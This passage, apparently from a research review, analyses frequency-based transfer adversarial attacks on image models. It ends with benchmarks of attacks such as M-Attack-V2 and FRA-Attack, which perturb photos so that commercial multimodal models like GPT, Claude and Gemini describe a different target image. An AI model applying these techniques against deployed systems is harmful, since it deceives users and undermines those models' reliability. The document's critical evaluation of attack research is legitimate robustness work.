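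where J_n contains the derivatives of patch n's features with respect to the pixels. The DCT along the list affects how ∂L/∂e_n varies from patch to patch. J_n determines which pixel changes would produce the desired features, and those changes can have any spatial frequency. Suppose that the target image has fine fabric on the left and a smooth wall on the right. The contrast between the two halves is near component 28 in the list, but making the left half of the source image look like fabric may require changes that alternate every few pixels. A low-pass filter on the gradient would weaken those changes, even though they would lower the alignment loss.

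## How does filtering the gradient change the perturbation?

Several attacks filter the surrogate's input gradient before each step. The filters are meant to remove the part of the gradient that is specific to the surrogate. The attacker computes the gradient, filters it, usually adds it to the momentum, and then takes the sign. The perturbation can therefore have a different spectrum from the filtered gradient.

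### Averaging over shifted images

Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, did not start from frequency. They compared maps of the image regions that classifiers rely on, and found that ordinary classifiers had similar maps while defended models had different ones. A perturbation fitted to one image in one position might therefore miss the regions that a defended model uses. Their translation-invariant attack looks for one perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image, by maximising

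$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, J\big(T_{ij}(x^*), y\big)$$

where T_ij shifts the image by i and j pixels and the weights w_ij are usually smaller for larger shifts.

With shifts of up to ten pixels each way, this would take 441 gradients per step. Dong and colleagues avoid the cost by assuming that the gradient for a shifted image is nearly the same as for the original. Every term in the sum then contains the same gradient, moved back by the size of the shift, and the weighted sum is a convolution of that gradient with a small kernel W:

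$$x^*_{t+1} = x^*_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(W * \nabla_x J(x^*_t, y)\big)$$

The gradient can be filtered with a flat, linear or Gaussian kernel. A Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation of σ pixels is a low-pass filter. It multiplies a wave that repeats every P pixels by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/P^2}$, which is close to 1 for long waves and close to 0 for short ones. A flat kernel can reverse the sign of a wave. For example, averaging each value with its two neighbours turns 1, −1, 1, −1, … into −1/3, 1/3, −1/3, 1/3, …, so the attack would change this wave in the direction that lowers the loss.

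The attack blurs the gradient only because Dong and colleagues assume that the gradient stays in place when the image moves. This is an odd assumption for an attack named after translation invariance. If a network's loss really didn't change when the image moved, its gradient would move with the image, and shifting the gradients back and averaging them would give the original gradient, with no filtering. The assumption is exactly true of the strided convolution in the checkerboard example, whose gradient doesn't depend on the image, so averaging over shifts would smooth away this artefact. It is less plausible for the part of the gradient that follows an object's edges, which averaging over real shifted images should preserve better than convolution does. Dong and colleagues checked their assumption by plotting the loss on shifted images, but this doesn't show whether the gradient moves.

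The best translation-invariant attack fooled eight defences 82% of the time on average, but the method does worse against undefended models. In a benchmark by Wang and colleagues with a ResNet-50 surrogate and eight undefended victims, the translation-invariant attack averaged 53.5% and the momentum attack 63.7%. It was 15 points behind the momentum attack on ResNet-101 but level with it on ViT-B/16. Sharma and colleagues had already found the same contrast between defended and undefended victims for low-frequency masks with undefended surrogates.

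### The FGR filter

Frequency-domain gradient regularisation (FGR), from Yuan and colleagues, filters the DCT of the gradient G directly. It multiplies each coefficient by a factor that depends only on its frequency, and then transforms back:

$$\tilde{G} = \mathrm{IDCT}\big(\phi(d) \cdot \mathrm{DCT}(G)\big), \qquad \phi(d) = (1-d)^p$$

d is the coefficient's distance from the constant component, scaled so that the maximum is 1. With the default p = 1.5, the factor is 0.65 at d = 0.25 and 0.35 at d = 0.5. The highest-frequency purely horizontal wave has a d of about 0.70 and is reduced to 16% of its amplitude.

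FGR is much gentler than a typical blur. For waves that vary along one axis of a 224-pixel image, the two filters keep these shares of the amplitude:

| Wave repeats every | 32 pixels | 16 pixels | 8 pixels | 4 pixels | 2 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel, σ = 2 pixels | 93% | 73% | 29% | 0.7% | 0% |
| FGR, p = 1.5 | 93% | 87% | 75% | 52% | 16% |

FGR's surrogates are vision transformers, and a patch grid like that of ViT-B/16 would produce a gradient pattern that repeats every 16 pixels. FGR is supposed to remove such artefacts, but it would leave 87% of the slowest wave in that pattern.

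Yuan and colleagues call FGR model-agnostic because the factor uses nothing computed from the surrogate, and they say it therefore preserves transferable directions "by construction". The construction guarantees only that the filter preserves low frequencies. Whether these are the transferable directions is an empirical question, and the filter treats a shared direction and a surrogate-specific one the same way if they have the same frequency.

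### Does FGR preserve the gradient's direction?

Yuan and colleagues also argue that FGR preserves the spatial direction of the gradient. They contrast FGR with a method that divides the spectrum into three bands and clips unusually large coefficients in each.

A DCT coefficient is a real number, so its phase is just its sign, and FGR can't reverse that sign because it multiplies the coefficient by a factor that is never negative. FGR also preserves the ratio between two coefficients at the same distance d. But it changes the ratio between coefficients at different distances, as the paper's second lemma states, and this changes the gradient's direction. For example, if a gradient has only two coefficients, both equal to 1, at d = 0.25 and d = 0.5, FGR changes them to 0.65 and 0.35, which turns the gradient by about 16 degrees. If a gradient has equal energy at every frequency, FGR turns it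 by about 32 degrees.

A filter would leave the gradient's direction unchanged only if it multiplied every frequency present in the gradient by the same positive constant. The sign step would then give the same result as without the filter, so the filter would not change the perturbation.

The argument against clipping has a similar problem. Yuan and colleagues show that the clipped gradient can point in a different direction from FGR's output, but this only shows that the two methods differ. Both outputs should be compared with the original gradient, since both methods change its direction. Clipping also preserves signs, as long as the permitted range includes zero. Preserving signs isn't enough for good transfer, since three of the exponents that Yuan and colleagues tried did worse than no filter.

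Keeping the signs does have one useful consequence. For a small step along the filtered gradient, the surrogate's loss changes in proportion to

$$\sum_{u,v} \phi(d)\, \hat{G}(u,v)^2$$

where Ĝ(u,v) are the DCT coefficients of the gradient. No term is negative, so the step still moves the surrogate's loss the right way. The guarantee applies to steps along the filtered gradient itself. If the filter is strong enough, taking the sign afterwards can break it.

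### What the sign step undoes

The sign step puts back some of the high frequencies that the filter removed. For example, the slow wave (0.92, 0.38, −0.38, −0.92) is the k = 1 wave of a four-point DCT and contains no other frequency. Its signs, (1, 1, −1, −1), have coefficients of 1.85 at k = 1 and −0.77 at k = 3, so about 15% of the energy is now at the highest frequency.

In a longer row, the sign step turns a low-frequency wave into a square wave. About 81% of the energy stays at the original frequency, and most of the rest moves to three and five times that frequency. If the original frequency is very low, the energy that moves may therefore still be at fairly low frequencies.

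The sign step undoes more of the filtering when the gradient resembles random noise. If the filtered values have a Gaussian distribution, only 2/π (64%) of the energy after the sign step follows the filtered spectrum, and the rest spreads over a wider range. For example, if the original gradient has a flat spectrum, the components below half the maximum frequency on both axes hold 25% of the energy. FGR raises this share to 66%, and the sign step then lowers it to between a half and two-thirds.

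Maiya and colleagues point out that this leakage disappears if the attacker limits the total length of the perturbation instead of the change at each pixel. They kept the sign step to stay compatible with a standard test.

The sign step also makes the effect of a filter hard to predict, because the filter matters only at pixels where it changes the gradient's sign. The same filter can therefore have no effect in one part of an image and remove all the fast variation in another. In the gradient (3, 1, 3, 1), all four values stay positive however much the filter weakens the alternation, so the filter doesn't change the step. The gradient (3, −1, 3, −1) has an average of 1 and an alternation of size 2. Without a filter, its signs are (1, −1, 1, −1), which is pure alternation. If a filter keeps 35% of the alternation, the gradient becomes (1.7, 0.3, 1.7, 0.3) and the step is (1, 1, 1, 1), which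 has no alternation.

An attacker can avoid the leakage by filtering after the sign step, as Sharma and colleagues did, but this uses less of the pixel budget. Removing the k = 3 wave from (1, 1, −1, −1) leaves (1.21, 0.5, −0.5, −1.21), which exceeds the limit at both ends. Scaling it down to fit gives (1, 0.41, −0.41, −1), which has only 59% of the energy the budget allows.

### Learning which coefficients to keep

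FGR applies the same filter to every image. In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Centralized Perturbation*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2023) argue that a model's sensitivity to each frequency varies between images, so they choose which frequencies to keep at every step. They separate an ordinary sign step into one brightness channel and two colour channels, apply a DCT, and multiply each channel's coefficients by its own 8×8 mask of zeros and ones. Because they apply the mask after the sign step, the removed frequencies can return only when they clip the result to the pixel limit.

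Wu and colleagues update the masks by applying them to the whole perturbed image and adjusting them to raise the surrogate's loss. They keep the highest-scoring 90% of the mask entries for brightness and 5% for each colour, a third of the total. They describe the surviving coefficients as the dominant features of the image, which models share, but the update doesn't quite select for these. It raises an entry if the image's content at that frequency pushes the surrogate away from the correct label, and lowers it if the content helps the surrogate recognise the object. It also uses only the surrogate, so it doesn't test whether another model would respond in the same way.

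It is unclear which frequencies each mask entry controls. According to the paper, the DCT is applied to the full image and the coefficients are then cut into 8×8 blocks. The same mask would apply to every block, so each entry would control frequencies spread across the whole range, from lowest to highest. JPEG cuts the image into blocks first and then applies the DCT to each block, so each entry would control one frequency. The ablation below fits the JPEG order better, because masks meant to keep low frequencies gave very different results from masks meant to keep high ones.

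The method raised success by 11.7% on average on undefended victims and by 10.5% on adversarially trained ones. But the comparison favours the masked attack. Wu and colleagues allow it three times the pixel limit of the ordinary attack because the masks delete two-thirds of the coefficients, and they call this the same budget. If the energy is spread evenly over the coefficients, the masks leave a third of it. Tripling the amplitude multiplies this by nine, so the masked perturbation could have three times the energy of the ordinary one.

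The ablation is more informative, provided that all the masks had the same limit. Wu and colleagues replaced the learned masks with random ones or with fixed masks that kept only low or only high frequencies. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, the averages over their six undefended victims were as follows. (SI-NI-FGSM is a variant of the momentum attack that looks ahead before computing each gradient and averages over scaled copies of the image.)

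| Coefficients kept | Momentum attack | SI-NI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| All (ordinary attack) | 32.0% | 27.8% |
| Random, fixed at the start | 31.4% | 34.5% |
| Random, redrawn at each step | 31.7% | 28.5% |
| Low frequencies only | 40.0% | 40.3% |
| Learned | 41.0% | 42.4% |

With only high frequencies, success mostly fell to zero. Most of the advantage over random masks therefore comes from keeping low frequencies, and learning the mask adds one or two points. We can't tell from the first row whether masking itself helps, because the ordinary attack had a lower pixel limit.

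In a separate test, attack success rose steadily as Wu and colleagues moved more of the retained coefficients from the colour channels to brightness. Part of the method's gain may therefore come from favouring brightness over colour rather than from its choice of spatial frequencies.

### Suppressing redundant channels

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization*, try to remove the surrogate-specific component without using frequency to identify it. Their attack, COGO, changes the spectrum of the input image ("commonality enhancement") and modifies the gradient as it passes back through a vision transformer's attention layers ("individuality suppression").

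The features in each layer are divided into channels, and the suppression rule reduces the weight of redundant ones, on the theory that they make the attack overemphasise a few features of the surrogate. Gao and colleagues compare the gradients of randomly chosen pairs of channels using correlation and mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships. If either measure is well above its average, they lower the weight of the channels involved, though never below a tenth.

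Channels that are redundant within one model aren't necessarily specific to it. Several channels might respond to the same feature because it is very useful for recognising objects, in which case other models may well have learned it too. Gao and colleagues don't compare the suppressed channels with those of any other model.

They have a different rule for transformers that carry an extra token, such as one used to learn from a teacher model. They multiply the gradient of this token by

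$$c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-r}}$$

where r is the size of the extra token's gradient divided by the size of the main tokens' gradient. Since r can't be negative, c is always at least 0.5, and it grows with r. If the extra token's gradient is three times as large as the main one, it keeps 95% of its size. If it is a tenth as large, it keeps 52%. The rule therefore suppresses the extra token least when it dominates.

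COGO beat the strongest earlier method, GNS-HFA, by 7.2% on average against other vision transformers and by 2.3% against convolutional networks. The ablation separates its two parts:

| Parts used | Vision transformers | Convolutional networks | Adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46.6% | 30.5% | 9.8% |
| Suppression only | 62.4% | 45.9% | 22.8% |
| Enhancement only | 72.6% | 56.2% | 32.2% |
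| Both | 78.0% | 63.7% | 36.8% |

Suppression adds 13 to 16 points on its own but only 5 to 8 when enhancement is already in use, so their effects seem to overlap. The result also depends on where suppression is applied. When Gao and colleagues extended it to the layers that process each patch separately, average success in another test fell from 57.9% to 46.4%.

These results show that weakening some gradients in the attention layers helps. Gao and colleagues don't compare this with weakening randomly chosen channels by the same amount, so the results don't establish that redundancy is the right way to choose them. They also don't measure the spectrum of the resulting input gradient, so suppression could act as a low-pass filter or have no consistent relation to frequency.

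### Keeping the high frequencies

Season (Wang et al., 2026) keeps the gradient's high frequencies but processes them separately from the low ones. It blurs the gradient with a Gaussian kernel to get the low-frequency part and treats the remainder as the high-frequency part. Each part has its own momentum and sign step, and Season adds the two steps together.

Season adds the signs of the gradient's two parts, which gives them equal strength whatever their original sizes. For example, a perfect split separates (3, −1, 3, −1) into an average, (1, 1, 1, 1), and an alternation, (2, −2, 2, −2). Adding their signs gives (2, 0, 2, 0), which has half its energy in the average and half in the alternation. An ordinary sign step would keep only the alternation. Season gets the same result from (3, 1, 3, 1), where an ordinary sign step would keep only the average.

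The first of two refinements is a mask based on saliency, meaning how strongly the loss responds to each pixel of the clean image. Season keeps the high-frequency gradient at full weight for the 15% of pixels with the lowest saliency and multiplies it by 0.7 elsewhere. Wang and colleagues want to push fine texture into the background and protect the shape of the main object. But according to the paper's equations, the mask should have almost no effect, because the next step takes only the sign of this part of the gradient, and multiplying by 0.7 doesn't change the sign. Momentum doesn't change this result, because the mask stays the same throughout the attack and so scales every gradient in a pixel's running sum equally.

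The other refinement is a projection that makes the high-frequency perturbation δ_H orthogonal to the low-frequency one, δ_L. It subtracts a multiple c of δ_L from δ_H, where c measures their overlap. The total perturbation is then

$$\delta_L + (\delta_H - c\,\delta_L) = (1-c)\,\delta_L + \delta_H$$

A Gaussian blur only partly removes middle frequencies, so they appear in both parts of the gradient and c is likely to be positive. The projection then gives the low-frequency part less weight in the total, although Wang and colleagues present the projection as a way to protect that part.

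The ablation added these elements to the momentum attack and averaged success over three victims. Splitting the gradient raised success from 53.0% to 54.8%. Adding either the mask or the projection raised it to 56.4%, and using both gave 56.8%. The effect of the mask suggests that the code differs from the equations, so it is unclear what this comparison isolates. The gain from splitting came almost entirely from the two victims that were not convolutional. On ViT-B/16, for example, success rose from 29.9% to 33.9%, while on ResNet-101 it stayed at about 90%. But splitting also doubles the step at every pixel where the two signs agree, so ruling out step size as the cause would require testing the ordinary attack with a larger step.

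Season raised success by an average of 6.6 percentage points across eight base attacks and eight undefended victims. One of the largest gains was for the translation-invariant attack, which rose from 53.5% to 69.0%. That attack blurs the gradient before Season splits it, and the separate sign step then restores the remaining high frequencies to full strength. Wang and colleagues conclude that Season recovers useful high-frequency signals that the blur had suppressed. If they are right, the high frequencies of an ordinary surrogate's gradient aren't mostly noise.

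The gains were smaller in a second experiment with five convolutional surrogates, two base attacks and two pixel budgets. Across the 20 combinations, the change ranged from −0.6 to +3.6 points and averaged +1.1.

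## How does varying the input's spectrum affect transfer?

Another family of attacks changes the image rather than the gradient. At each step, the attacker makes several copies of the current image, randomly alters the spectrum of each, and averages the surrogate's gradients over the copies. A direction that helps with only one version of the spectrum should then cancel out. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced the main example, the Spectrum Simulation Attack, in *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack*. They designed it as a substitute for attacking many surrogates at once, which takes more computation.

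### Spectrum saliency maps

Long and colleagues argue that classifiers look at similar regions of a picture, because the object is in the same place for all of them, but rely on different frequencies. (Dong and colleagues had based their translation-invariant attack on a difference in regions, between ordinary and defended classifiers.) To display the difference in frequencies, they define a model's spectrum saliency map as the gradient of the loss with respect to the image's DCT coefficients:

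$$S = \frac{\partial J(\mathrm{IDCT}(X),\, y)}{\partial X}, \qquad X = \mathrm{DCT}(x)$$

Each entry in the map gives the rate at which the loss changes as one wave in the image grows. Because the DCT is orthonormal, the map is the DCT of the input gradient, which is the array that FGR filters. If the gradient is (3, 1, 3, 1), the map is (4, 0.77, 0, 1.85). Fourier sensitivity is closely related but squares the entries, which removes their signs.

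Long and colleagues averaged the maps over all their test images for three ordinary classifiers and one adversarially trained one, and the four averaged maps look clearly different. An attacker who knew the victim's map could rescale the surrogate's map to match it, but a transfer attacker doesn't know it. Long and colleagues therefore rescale the input's spectrum at random, so that the resulting copies stand in for a range of possible victims.

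### How the random rescaling works

The attack transforms each copy of the image x as follows:

$$T(x) = \mathrm{IDCT}\big(M \odot \mathrm{DCT}(x + \xi)\big)$$

Here ξ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 16 brightness levels, M contains a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 for each coefficient, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The attack averages the gradient over 20 copies of the input transformed this way before each sign step.

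The factors and the noise mainly affect different frequencies. The factors typically change a coefficient by 29%, so they have the largest effect where coefficients are large, which in photographs is at low frequencies. For example, the constant coefficient sets the overall brightness, so one copy may be half as bright as the original and another 50% brighter. The noise adds the same expected energy at every frequency. It typically changes a coefficient more than the factors do if the coefficient is below about 55 (with brightness from 0 to 255), which includes most high-frequency coefficients.

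By the chain rule, the factors multiply the gradient as well as the image. The saliency map for a copy is therefore M ⊙ S, where M contains the factors and S is computed at the altered image. Suppose the gradient there is still (3, 1, 3, 1) and the factors are 0.6 for k = 0, 1.4 for k = 1 and 1.3 for k = 3. The map becomes (2.4, 1.07, 0, 2.40), which corresponds to a gradient of about (2.55, −0.08, 2.48, −0.15). The gradient has changed sign at the second and fourth pixels, as it might with a different surrogate.

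But this imitation is limited. The factors are always positive, so they can't reverse the sign of a coefficient, which determines whether a small change at that frequency helps or hurts the attack on the victim. The factors also average 1. If the surrogate's gradient were the same for every copy, their effect would average out over many copies and leave (3, 1, 3, 1) again, so any lasting effect must come from the network responding differently to the altered images.

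One argument for the method is Long and colleagues' finding that the average map over five copies "can cover almost all those of other models", while two attacks that transform pixels give less varied maps. This finding supports the method less strongly because a map spread over the whole spectrum would cover any other map, whether or not their signs agreed.

### Results in 2022

The attack was a large improvement at the time. Long and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16/255, using each of four models in turn as the surrogate. Combined with momentum, it had an average success rate of 88.8% on six ordinary classifiers, which was 6.3 to 12.2 points higher than three other recent attacks. These averages include the surrogate itself, on which every attack almost always succeeded. Excluding the surrogate, the lead was 6.8 to 14.8 points. The plain momentum attack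 averaged only 52.1% on the remaining classifiers, but it computes one gradient per step, while Long and colleagues' attack computes 20.

For the test on nine defended models, perturbations were computed on all four surrogates together, with random resizing, translation and scaling added to the attack. The attack reached a success rate of 95.4%, which was 5.6 to 23.1 points higher than five other combined attacks. The smallest gain was over Admix, which mixes a little of another photograph into each copy of the input. This comparison is the most informative because Admix had the same additions.

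### What later methods vary

Later researchers have altered different parts of the spectrum, for different reasons.

In *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples Through Mixed-Frequency Inputs*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2024) replace the image's high frequencies with those of images from other classes, or blend the two. They want to break the link the surrogate has learned between high-frequency features and labels, because they believe it makes perturbations overfit the surrogate.

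In *Exploring Frequencies via Feature Mixing and Meta-Learning for Improving Adversarial Transferability*, Weng, Luo and Li (2024) average the perturbed image's features at a random layer of the surrogate with stored features from the low- and high-frequency parts of the clean image. In one version, the network receives only the low-frequency part of the perturbed image. This version worked better against adversarially trained victims, while using the full image worked better against ordinary ones. To combine the two, they use a meta-learning procedure. They take several trial steps using the low-frequency version, compute gradients for the full image at each trial point, and use both sets of gradients for the real step.

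FACL-Attack, by Yang and colleagues, trains a network to generate perturbations. During training they randomise the low and high frequencies of each photograph and try to preserve the middle ones. They reason that shape (middle) varies less between kinds of photograph than colour (low) and texture (high) do. An extra loss pushes the middle-frequency features of the clean and perturbed images apart and keeps their other features close.

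In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via High-Frequency Augmentation and Hierarchical-Gradient Fusion*, Zheng, Wan and colleagues (2025) present the Frequency-Space Attack (FSA), which rescales the whole spectrum and adds noise meant to favour high frequencies. They expect high frequencies to matter more for effective perturbations.

In *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) use altered copies of an image only to decide which features to attack. To make a copy, they replace some blocks of the image with blocks from other pictures, then add to its spectrum a weaker version of itself, rotated by up to 45 degrees. They weight each feature in a middle layer by its average gradient over the copies, and the attack then reduces the weighted sum of the features. They say earlier attacks of this type disturbed an image's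 content but neglected its texture.

The most recent method is frequency-consistent regularisation, from *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Attacks via Frequency-Consistent Regularization* (2026). It uses several views of the image that preserve low frequencies, and picks the frequency range at random each time so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one spectral pattern. It improved transfer to both ordinary and adversarially trained victim models, often more for the adversarially trained ones.

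The table gives average ASRs, except in the last row, which gives the victims' remaining accuracy (lower means a stronger attack). The second, third and fourth rows use Inception v3 as the surrogate.

| Method | Frequencies altered | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | High | A combination of four earlier techniques | Defended: 59.7% → 73.5–74.5% |
| Weng and colleagues | Low and high, through features | Spectrum Simulation Attack | Ordinary: 85.6% → 89.0%; adversarially trained: 49.3% → 77.5% |
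| Zheng and colleagues | All, with more noise intended for high | Spectrum Simulation Attack | Defended: 34.1% → 68.1% |
| Luo and colleagues | All | Random deletion of pixels | Ordinary: 76.8% → 82.5%; adversarially trained: 36.8% → 44.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | Low and high | The same generator without the additions | Other kinds of photograph: 51.1% → 44.1% |

We can compare results within a row but not between rows. Weng et al. and Zheng et al. both ran the Spectrum Simulation Attack from Inception v3, with the same number of copies and the same pixel budget. On the same three adversarially trained victims, the attack averaged 49.3% in Weng et al.'s study and 34.0% in Zheng et al.'s. Their test images may have differed, but the gap is larger than many of the gains these papers report.

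### Hidden low-pass filters

Replacing high frequencies and preserving low ones look like opposite strategies, but they can have the same effect on the gradient. Let P be a low-pass filter, x the image and x′ a picture from another class. When Qian and colleagues swap the high frequencies, the copy is

$$T(x) = Px + (x' - Px') + \xi$$

The image x now affects the copy only through its low frequencies. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to x is P∇J, so the method implicitly applies the low-pass filter P to the gradient. With the paper's settings, the filter keeps about 35% of the frequency components of a 299×299 image. The blended version instead scales the original high frequencies by a random factor between 0 and 1. If the gradient is otherwise similar for each copy, its high frequencies lose half their amplitude on average.

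The same thing happens when Weng and colleagues feed only the low-frequency part of the perturbed image to the surrogate. Their comparison is useful because everything else in the attack stays the same:

| Part of the perturbed image used | Three ordinary victims | Four adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| All frequencies | 90.9% | 61.0% |
| Low frequencies only | 85.9% | 78.7% |
| Low for trial steps, then all | 89.0% | 79.6% |

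Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern for low-frequency masks when the surrogate was an ordinary network. Weng and colleagues saw it even when they left out the feature mixing. Their finished perturbations also had more low-frequency distortion than those of five other attacks (570 by the paper's measure, compared with 311–320), although the total distortion was similar.

Frequency-consistent regularisation would filter the gradient in this way if its views discard everything outside the preserved range. Averaging over random ranges would then act as a gradual low-pass filter, because the higher a frequency is, the fewer views would keep it. This would be consistent with the larger gains against adversarially trained victims.

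FSA contains a more obvious low-pass filter. After computing the gradient, Zheng and colleagues add together a series of blurred and shrunken versions of it, giving the coarser ones more weight. The "high-frequency" part of the method may not favour high frequencies. According to the printed formula, they multiply the noise by a weight that grows towards the bottom right corner of the image, and only then apply the Fourier transform. The noise's expected energy is therefore still the same at every frequency.

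In their main comparisons, Zheng and colleagues tested FSA only on defended models, against which low-pass filtering had already helped other attacks. Each half of the method beat the momentum attack on its own, so the smoothing can't be the only cause of the gain. But FSA's success isn't evidence that amplifying high frequencies improves transfer.

### The diversity explanation

The Spectrum Simulation Attack has no hidden low-pass filter, because its random factors average 1 at every frequency. Luo and colleagues' method has none either, because it uses the altered copies to weight features and then computes the pixel gradient from the unaltered perturbed image. Low-pass filtering therefore does not explain these gains. The simplest alternative explanation is that averaging over varied copies removes whatever depends on the exact image.

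Suppose one component of the gradient is the same for all 20 copies, while another has the same size but a random sign each time. After averaging, the first keeps its full strength and the second keeps about 22% (1/√20). Averaging can weaken components at any frequency, but only if they vary between copies, so it wouldn't remove a stable quirk of the surrogate, such as a strong response to a green tint.

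If diversity is the cause, altering other bands should work about as well. Yang and colleagues tested this by randomising all frequencies instead of only the low and high ones. These are the victims' remaining accuracies:

| Training | Other kinds of photograph | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 51.07% | 24.86% |
| All frequencies randomised | 47.24% | 21.68% |
| Low and high randomised | 46.24% | 20.28% |
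| Low and high randomised, with the extra loss | 44.05% | 19.66% |

Randomising the whole spectrum gave more than half the gain of the full method. It's unclear whether that run included the extra loss. If it didn't, it should be compared with the third row, and the choice of band added only about one point.

Even that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the band. According to their equation, Yang and colleagues add noise of eight brightness levels to the whole image before the DCT, so the middle frequencies they mean to preserve receive as much noise as the others. Their random factors then change each coefficient by at most 1%, which is negligible beside the noise unless the coefficient is very large. Most of the randomisation is therefore ordinary noise at all frequencies.

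Luo and colleagues first added noise to a square region at the high-frequency corner of the DCT grid and found that transfer improved as they enlarged the region. They interpret this as support for altering high frequencies. But enlarging the region adds lower frequencies, and the largest region starts at an index of only about 40 to 60 out of 299. The trend suggests that altering more of the spectrum helps. They didn't test a region of the same size at the low-frequency end.

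Attacks that don't use frequency can also match or beat the Spectrum Simulation Attack. Block shuffle and rotation (BSR), a 2024 attack, cuts each copy of the input into four blocks, then shuffles and rotates them. In the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, both attacks used 20 copies, and BSR was 8 to 20 points ahead on defended models, depending on the surrogate. FSA beat BSR by 23.6 points with Inception v3 as the surrogate, but by only 2.8 with a ResNet-101.

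### When the kind of variation matters

When Long and colleagues applied the same noise and random factors directly to the pixels, with Inception v3 as the surrogate, the attack was 15.0 points weaker than the version that used the DCT. They conclude that the frequency domain captures more of the essential differences between models.

A simpler possible reason is that the surrogate may recognise the object less well in the pixel version, which would make the surrogate's gradient a poorer guide. In both versions, the random factors change the image by one-twelfth of its energy on average. In the DCT version, most of this change is at low frequencies, where the image has most of its energy, so it produces shifts in brightness and soft blotches. In the pixel version, the change is spread evenly over the spectrum. A mid-grey pixel typically changes by 37 levels, independently of its neighbours,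 which covers the picture in heavy grain.

The effect of block size fits this account. When Long and colleagues cut the image into blocks before applying the DCT, success was lowest with small blocks and highest when one block covered the whole image. If each small block has its own random factors, its brightness changes separately from that of its neighbours, and the copy has sharp edges between blocks.

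Random changes to pixels can still work well, depending on how the attack uses them. Weng and colleagues compared the Spectrum Simulation Attack with two attacks that sample 20 points near the image. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, variance tuning averaged 60.0% over seven models, while the gradient relevance attack (GRA) averaged 72.9%, slightly more than the 72.0% for spectrum simulation. GRA also beat spectrum simulation against every adversarially trained victim with every surrogate, but spectrum simulation did better in 11 of the 12 pairs of ordinary models.

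Luo and colleagues' results also depend on the type of victim, but in the other direction. With the rotated spectrum alone, their attack had an average success rate of 74.9% on ordinary victims, while an earlier attack that deletes random pixels to find important features reached 76.8%. On adversarially trained victims, the rotated spectrum did better, with 42.1% against 36.8%. The figures come from separate experiments, so the two-point difference on ordinary victims may mean little. Deleting random pixels worked about as well on those victims as changing the spectrum.

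## What do tests on commercial multimodal models show?

Most of the experiments described so far attacked image classifiers that anyone can download. Commercial MLLMs are a harder test because their makers don't publish the design or training data of their vision encoders. Yuan and colleagues tested their method, FRA-Attack, on nine commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and on six open models. The method's two frequency-based parts are the FGR gradient filter and the loss that aligns fast-varying patch features.

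The attack alters a source photograph so that the victim model describes a target photograph instead. The test used 1,000 pairs of photographs, three CLIP image encoders as surrogates and a pixel budget of 16/255.

### The earlier attacks

FRA-Attack's main competitors were three attacks that build on one another. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-Attack. At each step, it takes a random crop of the perturbed image, enlarges it to full size and changes the pixels to make the crop's features resemble those of the target. Of the versions Li and colleagues tried, matching whole images instead of crops produced the most similar features on the surrogates but the lowest ASR. They take this as a sign that crops prevent overfitting. M-Attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

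FOA-Attack, from *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025), also compares clusters of patch features. This raised the average attack success rate on five closed models from 58.6% to 68.4%.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced M-Attack-V2 in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. They found that M-Attack's gradients vary greatly from one crop to the next. For vision transformers, the cosine similarity between two crops' gradients was below 0.1 once the crops' shared area fell below 80% of their combined area. A ResNet-50's gradients were much more stable. The researchers attribute the instability to the transformer's patch grid, since moving the crop by a few pixels changes which pixels share a patch.

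Their remedy is to average the gradients of K crops. If each gradient is a common part plus a crop-specific part with variance σ², and the crop-specific parts have an average correlation of ρ, the variance left after averaging is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

With ten crops, this is a tenth of the original variance if ρ = 0 and 19% if ρ = 0.1. The method removes unstable parts of the gradient without any reference to their frequency. (A part that is stable across crops could still be specific to the surrogate.)

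Yuan and colleagues ran M-Attack-V2 with their own three surrogates and turned off its retrieval of extra images similar to the target, arguing that the standard task allows only one target image. These changes make the comparison more even, but the version they beat is probably weaker than the published one. In an ablation by Zhao and colleagues on 100 pairs, removing the crop averaging lowered the ASR by 14 points on GPT-6 Luna and 11 on GPT-6 Astra. Removing the extra images as well lowered it by another 12 and 8 points.

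### Results on 15 victims

FRA-Attack had the highest ASR on 14 of the 15 victims and beat M-Attack-V2 by 6.4 points on average. These are the results, in percent, for the six commercial models without extended reasoning and two of the open models:

| Victim | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | FRA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.0 | 30.9 | 41.2 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.4 | 27.3 | 37.9 | 44.5 |
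| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.2 | 51.3 | 64.5 | 76.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.1 | 49.2 | 62.9 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.8 | 30.9 | 47.5 | 50.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.9 | 47.5 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | 39.4 | 43.6 | 56.3 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B (open) | 18.9 | 22.1 | 30.2 | 28.0 |

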